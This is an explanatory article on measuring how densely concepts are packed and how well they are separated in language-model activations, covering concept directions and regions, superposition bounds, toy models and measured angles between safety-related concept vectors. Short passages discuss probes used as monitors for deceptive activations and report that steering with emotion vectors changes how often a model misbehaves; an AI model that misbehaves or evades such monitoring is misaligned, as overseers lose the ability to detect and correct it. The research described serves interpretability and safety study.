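# Measuring how densely concepts are packed and how well they are separated in neural network activations

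## Concepts as directions and as regions of activation space

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. Most treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and look in that space for concepts, which are properties of the input such as the sentiment of a film review or the day of the week a sentence mentions. Because points in a space have angles and distances between them, researchers can measure how crowded the concepts are and how well the network separates them. Researchers commonly picture a concept as either a direction or a region in this space. The choice affects what the measurements mean and can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

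### Activation vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. In a transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, each vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the sum as input and adds its output back to the sum. Every token has its own stream, but the attention part of each layer moves information between streams, so the vector at "Monday" also contains information about the words before it. An activation vector is the value of the stream at one layer and one token. It has d entries, where d ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones.

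The individual coordinates of an activation vector need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, together with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. The rotation would change the coordinates but preserve angles and distances, which is a good reason to base measurements on those instead.

As an invented example with d = 3, suppose someone records one activation vector for each of eight film reviews, four positive (P) and four negative (N). The last column holds a sentiment reading, explained below.

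| Review | Activation vector | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (5, 4, 5) | 7.0 |
| P2 | (3, −2, 5) | 5.8 |
| P3 | (4, 1, 6) | 7.2 |
| P4 | (4, 1, 4) | 5.6 |
| N1 | (2, 4, 1) | 2.0 |
| N2 | (0, −2, 1) | 0.8 |
| N3 | (1, 1, 2) | 2.2 |
| N4 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.6 |

### A concept as a direction

The mean of n vectors is their entry-by-entry average: μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ. The positive reviews have mean (4, 1, 5) and the negative ones (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives the difference of means, (3, 0, 4), which is the simplest estimate of a concept direction. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each reading in the table is the dot product of an activation with this direction, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, u · v = Σ uᵢvᵢ. All four positive reviews have readings above 5.5, and all four negative ones have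 readings below 2.3.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes finding a direction for truthfulness by averaging the activations of several true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones. The resulting vector also reflects any other difference between the two groups, such as length if the true statements happen to be shorter. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that other factors that co-occur in the dataset can contaminate any direction recovered from a finite set of contrasting examples.

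Another way to get a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier usually of the form w · x + b. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that the score is high on examples with the concept and low on the rest, and w is then the direction. Often more than one direction works. In the toy data, the first coordinate alone separates the reviews perfectly (cut at 2.5), and so does the third (cut at 3). The directions of these two probes are at right angles to each other, and neither matches the difference of means. The angle between "the sentiment direction" and another vector therefore depends partly on the estimation method.

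Both methods need labels. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does without them. As Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write it, the network computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where x is the activation, f is a list of non-negative numbers much longer than x, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while a sparsity constraint keeps nearly all entries of f at zero. Each entry (a "latent") comes with its own column of W_dec, a vector in activation space, so the SAE amounts to a large dictionary of directions and a rule for rebuilding any activation from a few of them. Somebody still has to look at the texts that switch a latent on and decide what it stands for. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), there is also growing evidence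 that SAEs often do worse than plain linear baselines.

To compare directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which ignores length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 for vectors at right angles, also called orthogonal. Suppose the toy model has a politeness direction (0, 3, 4). Its cosine with the sentiment direction is 16/25, or 0.64. Anyone who adds (3, 0, 4) to an activation to make it more positive will also raise its politeness reading by 0.64 × 5 = 3.2. A formality direction (0, 1, 0) has cosine 0 with sentiment, and the same addition leaves formality alone. That is why orthogonality matters so much in this literature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists it as a desirable property of directions and adds that in practice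 it is rarely perfect.

The angle between two concept vectors depends on the choice of inner product, so two researchers with the same vectors can report different angles. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, explains a proposal by Park, Choe and Veitch to replace the ordinary dot product with uᵀ Cov⁻¹ v, where Cov describes how the model's output word vectors vary. The replacement is meant to make concepts orthogonal if they can change independently, such as English to French and male to female.

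### A concept as a region

A direction has no location, and it leaves out how much the examples scatter. The region picture keeps both. It treats the activations of a concept's examples as a cloud with a centre, the mean μ, and a shape, which the covariance matrix records:

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The covariance matrix C is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate, and the others show which coordinates rise and fall together. For the four positive reviews, the rows are (0.5, 1.5, 0), (1.5, 4.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). The variance along any direction u of length one is uᵀCu. It is 0.5 along the sentiment direction and reaches its maximum of 5 along (1, 3, 0). The cloud is long and thin, and its long axis is mostly formality, with a smaller sentiment component.

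The positive review P1 is about 6.3 from P2, which is also positive, but only 5 from the negative review N1. The groups are poorly separated by a measure that compares the greatest distance within a group (6.3) with the distance between the two centres (5). But the reviews' positions along the sentiment direction separate the two groups without error. Both results are correct, so calling groups "well separated" is incomplete without naming the measure.

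The full covariance table for real activations is enormous (16 million entries at d = 4,000), so researchers approximate it. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted thousands of regions to activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B using a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that gives each region a centre and, in their setup, ten directions of spread. Some regions were narrow, such as one around the token "National", within which activations varied with how the surrounding text used the word. Others were broad, such as one covering films of many genres. A broad theme such as emotions typically extended over several neighbouring regions, so a concept need not fill exactly one region, just as it need not have exactly one direction.

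The two pictures also suggest different interventions. Adding (3, 0, 4) to N1 = (2, 4, 1) gives (5, 4, 5), which is P1, so the review changes sentiment but keeps its formality. Moving N1 all the way to the centre of the positive region gives (4, 1, 5) and erases what was particular to N1. Shafran and colleagues use both interventions. They move an activation part of the way towards a centre, because a centre is an absolute location, and they add offsets for variation inside a region.

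### The linear representation hypothesis

The direction picture is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* made this wording popular in 2022. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes a hidden state h that encodes concepts C₁ to Cₙ as a sum with one vector per concept, h = c₁ + … + cₙ. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the vectors have to overlap a little, which researchers call superposition.

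There is a lot of evidence that many concepts are represented roughly as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, the latitude and longitude of places and many others. But they criticize how the hypothesis is formulated. Its strong form, that every feature is a direction, is testable and has counterexamples, while its weak form, that some features are directions, can't be falsified because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls it "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

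Lee and colleagues propose always stating the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. A feature is then linearly represented if some linear readout Wx + b predicts it on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. These details change the answer. Their best example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. On the same network and the same games, linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The choice of dataset can matter just as much. GloVe word vectors, an older technique, scored 75% on one test of analogies such as king to queen, and below 30% on a larger one. The mathematical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and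 colleagues leave the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

People often confuse being able to read a concept off a model's activations with the model using that concept to produce its output. Probes are evidence only that the concept can be read. To support the claim that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activation and check that the output changes accordingly.

### Concepts that do not fit on a line

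Days of the week are the standard counterexample to the strong form of the claim that concepts are directions. They form a cycle, with Sunday followed by Monday, so no arrangement along a line keeps every pair of consecutive days adjacent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar SAE directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found groups in which the days, and also the months, sat in calendar order around a circle. To exclude groups that are just several separate features combined, they call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent (as with latitude and longitude) or that never occur together (as with breeds of dog). Real data meets this definition only to a degree, so they score how closely each feature meets it.

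They then tested whether the models use the circle. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set everything else in the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a model can have a circle without using it successfully for the task.

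Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that the 2022 wording of the linear representation hypothesis conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they combine linearly, which means they add up when several are present and scale with intensity. A circular feature contradicts only the first claim, and he considers the second far more important. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, formalise the additive view as a sum of low-dimensional curved surfaces ("manifolds"), with the ordinary hypothesis as the special case in which every surface is a ray. They find that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to break such surfaces into fragments. In an example from Goodfire, words that roughly rhyme with "-ore" form a curve. More than twenty SAE directions reconstruct it, and their labels,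 such as "words beginning with 'Hor'", never mention rhyme.

The weekday circle may not be a continuous ring. Olah suggested testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, and Engels and colleagues saw shifts of that kind for "very early" and "very late". Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. The shifts were real but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push off the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

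They also placed weekdays in ordinary web text. Activations of the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of the apparent overlap between days came from context, which shifts all seven together. When they swapped all seven days into each excerpt and subtracted the excerpt's own average, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the days formed seven distinct clusters. Seven regions, each with a centre and some spread, seem to fit these data better than a continuous curve. Weekdays are discrete, though, so the result may not carry over to concepts like colour or temperature.

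### What the measurements are for

One use of measuring how well concepts are separated is choosing probes and monitors. A monitor is a probe that runs alongside a model and flags, for example, activations that look deceptive. If deception and fiction lie close together along the probe's direction, the monitor will also flag novels, and it is better to know this before deploying it.

Steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, has the same problem as the toy politeness reading, because a vector that overlaps with other concepts changes them as well. The shape of a concept in activation space also affects steering. Goodfire trained a small model to predict images of a car in a valley and found that the car's position lay along a curve in activation space. Moving activations along the curve moved the car smoothly, but moving them in a straight line between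 two positions garbled the predicted image at some points along the way.

The most basic use of these measurements is to find out whether a model distinguishes two ideas. If two inputs gave identical activations at every token of some layer, everything after that layer would also be identical, and the model could not respond to them differently. Overlap on one measure is much weaker evidence that the model treats them alike, as the toy reviews show. Separation shows only that the distinction can be read from the activations.

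### Three meanings of "density"

In this literature, "density" can mean *packing density*, which is how many concept directions or regions share a space of given dimension and how close together they lie, or *point density*, which is how many observed activations fall in a small volume around a location. Either can be high where the other is low. A common word like "in", which occupies one of the narrow regions that Shafran and colleagues describe, can produce a tight clump of activations around a single concept. Thousands of rare concepts could also have directions at small angles to one another in a part of the space where activations rarely land.

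The remaining sense of density is how often a latent is active. SAE researchers call a latent "dense" if it is active on a large share of tokens; Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 10%. When they removed the subspace that the dense latents span and trained a new SAE on what was left, almost no dense latents reappeared, which suggests that the cause lies in the activations and not in the training. Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, and others track how uncertain the model's next prediction is. This kind of density doesn't measure how crowded the space is, and what follows covers only packing density and point density. Dense latents can still mislead anyone who counts directions, because they tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so that two dictionary entries describe a single line.

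## How many directions fit: bounds and toy models

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than d concepts has to let some of their directions overlap, and the resulting interference depends on how much they overlap. The theory usually starts with N directions chosen at random, because that case is the easiest to calculate.

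### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

If u and v are random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that v = (1, 0, …, 0) without changing the angle between them. The cosine of that angle, u · v, is then the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

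The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√d. In three dimensions that is 0.58, which is far from orthogonal. At d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, it is 0.036, or about two degrees from a right angle, and at d = 8,192 it is 0.011. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that as d grows, the distribution of angles between random vectors approaches a bell curve around 90 degrees with a spread of about 1/√d radians, however fast the number of vectors grows with d.

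With many directions there will be outliers, and these follow from the tail of the bell curve. The chance that a cosine exceeds some value t in size is roughly e^(−dt²/2). A given direction has N − 1 others to overlap with, so about N e^(−dt²/2) of them overlap with it by more than t. Its largest overlap should lie near the point where this expected number falls to one:

N e^(−dt²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln N / d).

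The number of directions, N, appears only inside a logarithm, so squaring it, say from ten thousand to a hundred million, raises the largest overlap by a factor of √2. Doubling the dimension cancels this increase.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, so the formula can be checked against it. For each direction's largest overlap, averaged over all directions, the formula gives √(2 × 9.70 / 768), or about 0.16, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 0.15. The estimate is slightly high because the simple exponential overstates how common large cosines are. (They also give a shortcut, √(ln N / d), which yields 0.11 for their benchmark and appears to be missing a factor of 2.) For ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.085, which is roughly half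 the benchmark's overlap with 600 million times as many directions.

The largest overlap among all pairs is a different number. There are about N²/2 pairs, and for this case Cai and colleagues' result is close to √(4 ln N / d), or 0.22 at the benchmark's size. Anyone who reports a "maximum cosine" should say which of these it is.

The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, but the exponent, dt²/2, can be small. If each direction's largest overlap is to stay around 0.1, 8,192 dimensions hold more than 10¹⁷ random directions, but 768 dimensions hold only about a hundred, which is fewer than the 768 that could be exactly orthogonal.

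### Whether careful placement helps

The Welch bound, published in 1974, limits how well any arrangement can do. To derive it, write all the cosines into an N-by-N table, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table add up to N, and at most d of them are nonzero because the vectors live in d dimensions. The squared entries of the table add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all d eigenvalues equal N/d. That minimum is N²/d. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves at least N(N − d)/d for the overlaps, spread over N(N − 1) entries, so

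largest |cosine| ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is 0.035. The typical cosine between random directions is 0.036, so their average squared overlap is only about 5% above the minimum possible.

It is less clear how far the largest overlap can be reduced. Random directions give 0.15, four times the Welch bound, but the bound may not be attainable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that optimally placed directions do essentially no better than random ones whenever N is far below 2^d, which covers every practical case. They also ran 100 steps of gradient descent to push the benchmark's directions apart, and the largest overlap was still 0.15.

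This claim is too strong in general, as a construction from coding theory shows. The construction uses a number system with 27 elements in which one can add, multiply and divide. This system has 27³ = 19,683 polynomials of the form a + bx + cx². Each polynomial corresponds to a 27-by-27 grid, with a 1 at the polynomial's value for each x and a 0 elsewhere, which can be read as a vector with 729 entries. Two different polynomials agree at no more than two values of x, so the cosine between their vectors is at most 2/27, or 0.074. This gives more directions than the benchmark in fewer dimensions, and the largest overlap is half as big. The gain is smaller for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, where the same method (with 89 elements and polynomials up to degree six) gives a largest overlap of 0.067, compared with 0.085 for random directions. The construction also has a higher average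 squared overlap in the 729-dimensional case, about twice the random value.

Placing directions at random is close to optimal for total overlap but only decent for the worst pair. Total overlap probably matters more, because many concepts are usually active at once.

### Interference depends on how many concepts are active

Suppose k concepts are active on a token, each with strength 1, so that the activation vector is the sum of their k directions. The reading for another concept is the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction w. It should be 0 because the concept is inactive, but it is instead the sum of k cosines. If the directions are random, the cosines have random signs and mostly cancel. Their variances add up to k/d, so the interference is typically about √(k/d). It is at most k times the largest absolute cosine, which happens when all k cosines have that size and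 the same sign.

The table shows this calculation for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. The last column counts the inactive concepts whose reading would exceed 0.5, halfway between absent and present.

| Active concepts (k) | Typical interference | Upper limit | False readings above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 34 | 0.21 | 5.1 | about 140 |
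| 100 | 0.36 | 15 | about 1,350 |

On average, 34 concepts are active per sample in SynthSAEBench. An interference of 0.21 is small next to a signal of 1, but with more than 16,000 inactive concepts, about 140 would look active by chance. False readings would then outnumber true ones four to one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves about one false reading but misses roughly one in six of the active concepts. The geometry is the same in every row of the table, so the change from near-perfect readings to mostly false ones comes entirely from the number of active concepts.

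A better readout can reduce this interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts in the benchmark and reached a mean F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Unlike a plain dot product with the concept's own direction, a trained probe can tilt away from the directions that interfere most.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, sorts the known guarantees by the kind of readout. If one fixed linear map has to read every possible combination of k active concepts out of N accurately, the required dimension grows almost as k², a result the survey credits to Garg and colleagues. A procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs a dimension of only about k ln(N/k), provided the directions are suitable, as random ones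 are. For k = 34 and N = 16,384, these come to 34² = 1,156 (before a further logarithmic factor) and about 210. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so they show how the requirements grow and are not exact thresholds. The linear guarantee also covers the hardest combinations of concepts, and a readout can do much better on average.

### Toy models of superposition

Nothing so far says that a network would choose to overlap its concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of N invented concepts ("features" in the paper). Each is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to d numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

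h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of concept i. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance.

With five concepts and two dimensions, the number of concepts the network represented depended on their sparsity. When the concepts were always active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU never represented more concepts than it had dimensions.

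Elhage and colleagues explain this as a competition between two terms in the loss. If Iᵢ is the importance of concept i, the loss without the ReLU behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², where the second sum runs over pairs with i ≠ j.

The left-hand term falls as the network represents more concepts, and the right-hand term penalises overlap. Without the ReLU, the penalty always outweighs the gain from an extra concept. The ReLU changes this because, when a single concept is active, it sets any negative interference to zero, so that interference adds no error. A negative bias b can remove small positive interference too. This reduces the penalty mainly for inputs with one active concept, which dominate when concepts are sparse.

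In the smallest case, two concepts share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, and each is fully present with probability p, independently of the other. Then h is 1, −1 or 0, and the ReLU readout is wrong only when both concepts are present, because they cancel to 0. At p = 0.1, this happens on 1% of inputs and both concepts are misread, so the expected squared error is 0.02. Storing one concept and always reading the other as absent gives an expected squared error of 0.1. According to Shi and colleagues, sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

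A low score for predicting a concept's value linearly is weak evidence that the concept is missing. In the same example, at p = 0.1, the ReLU readout recovers 89% of each concept's variance, but the best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the concepts become. If N concepts in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a bound in the survey implies that the best linear readout recovers on average at most d/N of the variance, which is under 5% for 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. A threshold can still separate present from absent concepts, as the benchmark's probes did.

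### Dimensionality as a measure of packing

To express how much room a concept has, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes concept i itself. A concept with a dimension to itself has D = 1. For two opposite concepts sharing one dimension, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each has D = 1/2. In the pentagon, every direction has two neighbours with cosine 0.31 and two with cosine −0.81. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so D = 2/5. The five values of D add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

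The values of D add up to at most d, which makes D a useful measure of packing density. For random directions of equal length, D is about 1/(1 + N/d). At the benchmark's size, that is 0.045 per concept, or 22 concepts per dimension. The sum over all 16,384 concepts is about 734 of the 768 dimensions, the same 5% shortfall as in the Welch calculation.

When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, the concepts' dimensionalities clustered at certain fractions as sparsity changed, instead of varying smoothly. These fractions corresponded to regular shapes: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues already suspected that the pattern was "too elegant to be true" and partly a quirk of the toy model. According to Shi and colleagues, a later toy model with a different loss produced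 one large shared block in cases where the original produced small shapes.

D also measures only angles, but how well an arrangement works depends on which combinations of concepts occur. Three concepts placed 120 degrees apart in a plane each have D = 2/3, the highest value all three can reach in a plane, and a ReLU readout perfectly recovers any one of them when it is active alone. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero and the activation vector is the same as when no concept is active, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

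### Correlated concepts

Most of this theory assumes that concepts occur independently, but in language many occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. Elhage and colleagues tested correlated concepts in 2022. Their networks tended to place concepts that occur together at right angles to each other. When there was no room for that, the networks placed them side by side, and in the tightest cases merged them into one direction. Concepts that never occur together tended to end up opposite each other.

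Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap between correlated concepts can help. As an extreme example, suppose two concepts always have the same value f, and both have the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension. Then h = √2 f, and reading either concept gives exactly f, half from its own signal and half from the interference. The error is zero even though the cosine between the directions is 1, the maximum. The network cannot tell when one concept occurs without the other, but that never happens in this data.

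Real data is less extreme, but a small number of shared patterns often accounts for much of the variation. The ReLU strategy needs a vector of length about one for every concept, so the squared lengths add up to about N. For a network that stores only the shared patterns, they add up to d. Prieto and colleagues therefore predicted that networks would tend to use shared patterns when d is small, or when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

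The first test used 12 synthetic concepts arranged in a cycle, with neighbours correlated. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the concepts around a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, it gave each concept its own dimension.

Then they trained the same kind of network on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in Wikipedia passages. At 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay on a circle, with seasonal words like "Christmas" next to the months they occur with. Applying principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, directly to the month columns of the data gave the same circle, so the network did not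 need to compute with dates to produce it.

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that superposition alone can't explain how SAE directions are arranged. If it could, any nearly orthogonal arrangement of the same concepts would work equally well, and maps of the directions should look random. Instead, related directions sit close together, and the weekdays form a circle. The word experiment partly answers this objection, because co-occurrence explains at least some of the arrangement there. Whether it explains most of the arrangement in a large language model is an open question, since such models are trained to predict text rather than to rebuild lists of words.

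A high measured cosine between two concept directions can therefore arise because the space has too little room to separate them, or because the concepts occur together and are represented better when their directions overlap.

### How many concepts a real model holds

None of these results gives the number of concepts in a real model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that superposition can be measured exactly in toy models, where the experimenter chooses the concepts, but not in real models, whose true concepts are unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume a billion concepts when they compare their benchmark's overlap to that in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

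Measuring the largest overlap t in a model and solving for N = e^(dt²/2) gives an unreliable estimate of the number of directions. Because t depends on N only through its logarithm, a small error in t produces a large error in N. At d = 4,096, a largest overlap of 0.10 implies about 800 million directions, and 0.11 implies about 58 billion, more than seventy times as many. The calculation also assumes that the directions are placed at random, and the weekday circles and the clusters of related SAE directions are evidence against that. The Welch bound does not help either, because it levels off at 1/√d as N grows and is nearly the same for a million concepts as for a trillion.

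The random-direction formulas work better as a null baseline. At d = 4,096, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. If activations spread equally in all directions, a measured cosine of 0.2 between two estimated concept directions is almost certainly not due to chance. Activations in real models usually don't spread equally, so the appropriate baseline can be much higher.

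## Measured angles between concept directions

Concept directions extracted from real language models overlap much more than random directions would. How much more depends partly on the researcher's choices, such as the origin and the inner product.

### A thousand concept vectors from stories

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted directions for 1,036 concepts that matter for AI safety. They paired each concept with an opposite, such as compassion with cruelty, because contrasting the same concept with a different opposite gives a different vector. The researchers supplied a short description of each pair, and two language models wrote stories based on it. The generator first invented a setup, then wrote one story for each side of the pair, with the same characters and progression. Across five languages and ten genres, this came to 1,000 stories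 per side and just over two million in total, at a cost of about $500.

They then ran the stories through six models with eight to nine billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. At every layer, they averaged the activations over each story's tokens, leaving out the first 50, then averaged over the stories on each side and subtracted one side's mean from the other's.

The table shows some cosines for "warmth vs coldness" at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. Each of the last three rows gives a median over all concepts, shown as a range across three models.

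| Vectors compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Warmth and empathy | 0.943 |
| Warmth and emotional availability | 0.887 |
| Warmth and care | 0.850 |
| Warmth and the other 1,035 concepts (median) | 0.163 |
| Two random directions (typical size) | 0.016 |
| One concept, two separate sets of 500 stories per side | 0.994–0.995 |
| One concept, stories by two different generators | 0.87 |
| One concept, two separate sets of 8 stories per side | 0.39–0.47 |

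The directions for warmth and empathy are only 19 degrees apart, but two estimates of a single concept, made from separate halves of the stories, are closer still, at about 6 degrees. For every concept in three models, the separation from the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, so close neighbours are not duplicate estimates of one direction. Cosines with warmth fall gradually from related to unrelated concepts, with no gap between the two groups.

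That noise estimate covers only the sampling of stories. Changing the model that writes the stories rotates a concept's vector by about 30 degrees, which is more than the angle between warmth and empathy. Comparing two concepts at this resolution makes sense only if the same model wrote both sets of stories.

Small samples would have hidden much of the structure. Estimation errors in two vectors are unrelated, so they pull the measured cosine towards zero. If two estimates of one concept agree with cosine r, a true cosine c between two concepts is measured as roughly r × c. With eight stories per side, r is about 0.43, and warmth and empathy would have a measured cosine of about 0.41. Yet the eight-story vectors classified new stories fairly well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. (AUROC is the probability that a random example from one side scores higher than a random example from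 the other.) Good classification therefore doesn't guarantee that the measured angle is reliable.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.943 comes from the model and how much from the stories. A story about a warm person usually shows empathy too, so the difference of means for warmth also includes empathy. Suppose the model had separate directions for warmth and empathy, at right angles, and each set of stories also contained the other concept at 71% strength. The measured vectors would be (1, 0.71) and (0.71, 1), which have a cosine of 0.94. Pairing the stories keeps the setting fixed but can't separate two concepts that appear together in the stories.

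### How many directions the whole set needs

The 1,036 vectors have more than half a million pairwise cosines. Scherbakov and colleagues summarise them with a participation ratio. They stack the vectors, scaled to length one, into a matrix and find its principal directions, or modes. If pᵢ is the share of the set's total squared length along mode i, the ratio is

PR = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

This measure is 1 if all vectors lie on one line and n if they spread evenly over n directions. At layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, it is 10.3.

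The participation ratio also gives the typical overlap, because the average squared cosine between the vectors is close to 1/PR, by the same algebra as in the Welch bound. Their typical cosine is therefore about 0.31. The same number of random directions would have a participation ratio of about 830 and a typical cosine of 0.016. Lack of room can't explain the difference, because all 1,036 directions would fit into 4,096 dimensions at right angles, and random placement would give a typical cosine of 0.016 however many other concepts the model stores.

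The concepts occupy more than ten dimensions, even though the ratio is 10.3. Four modes account for half of the total and six for 64%, but reaching 90% takes 46. Scherbakov and colleagues also report participation ratios in the hundreds, but these measure how many coordinates a single vector uses (a random vector would score about 1,365). Rotating the space changes these ratios, so they don't show how crowded the concepts are.

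The largest mode, with 24% of the total, runs roughly from good conduct to bad, with "earning trust" near one end and "exploitation" near the other. As an outside check, the researchers took the difference of means between five-star and one-star Amazon reviews. This difference had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept vector, which nearly coincides with the mode. The mode is probably large partly because many of the concept pairs contrast desirable with undesirable behaviour. A list of 1,036 physics concepts might well give different modes and a different ratio.

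Vectors from different models can't be compared directly because each model has its own coordinate system. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked the cosines with the other 1,035 concepts, then correlated these rankings between models. The median correlation was 0.987. Correlations were lowest for procedural concepts such as "exact closed-form solution", at 0.868. The angles are therefore not specific to one network. But all the models were given the same stories, so the agreement could also arise if the angles mostly reflected which concepts appear together in those stories.

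### Emotion vectors and the words in the stories

The story method builds on work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who extracted emotion vectors from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 earlier in 2026. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), related emotions have more similar vectors, and the main axes of variation approximate valence (pleasant to unpleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Steering with the vectors changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves.

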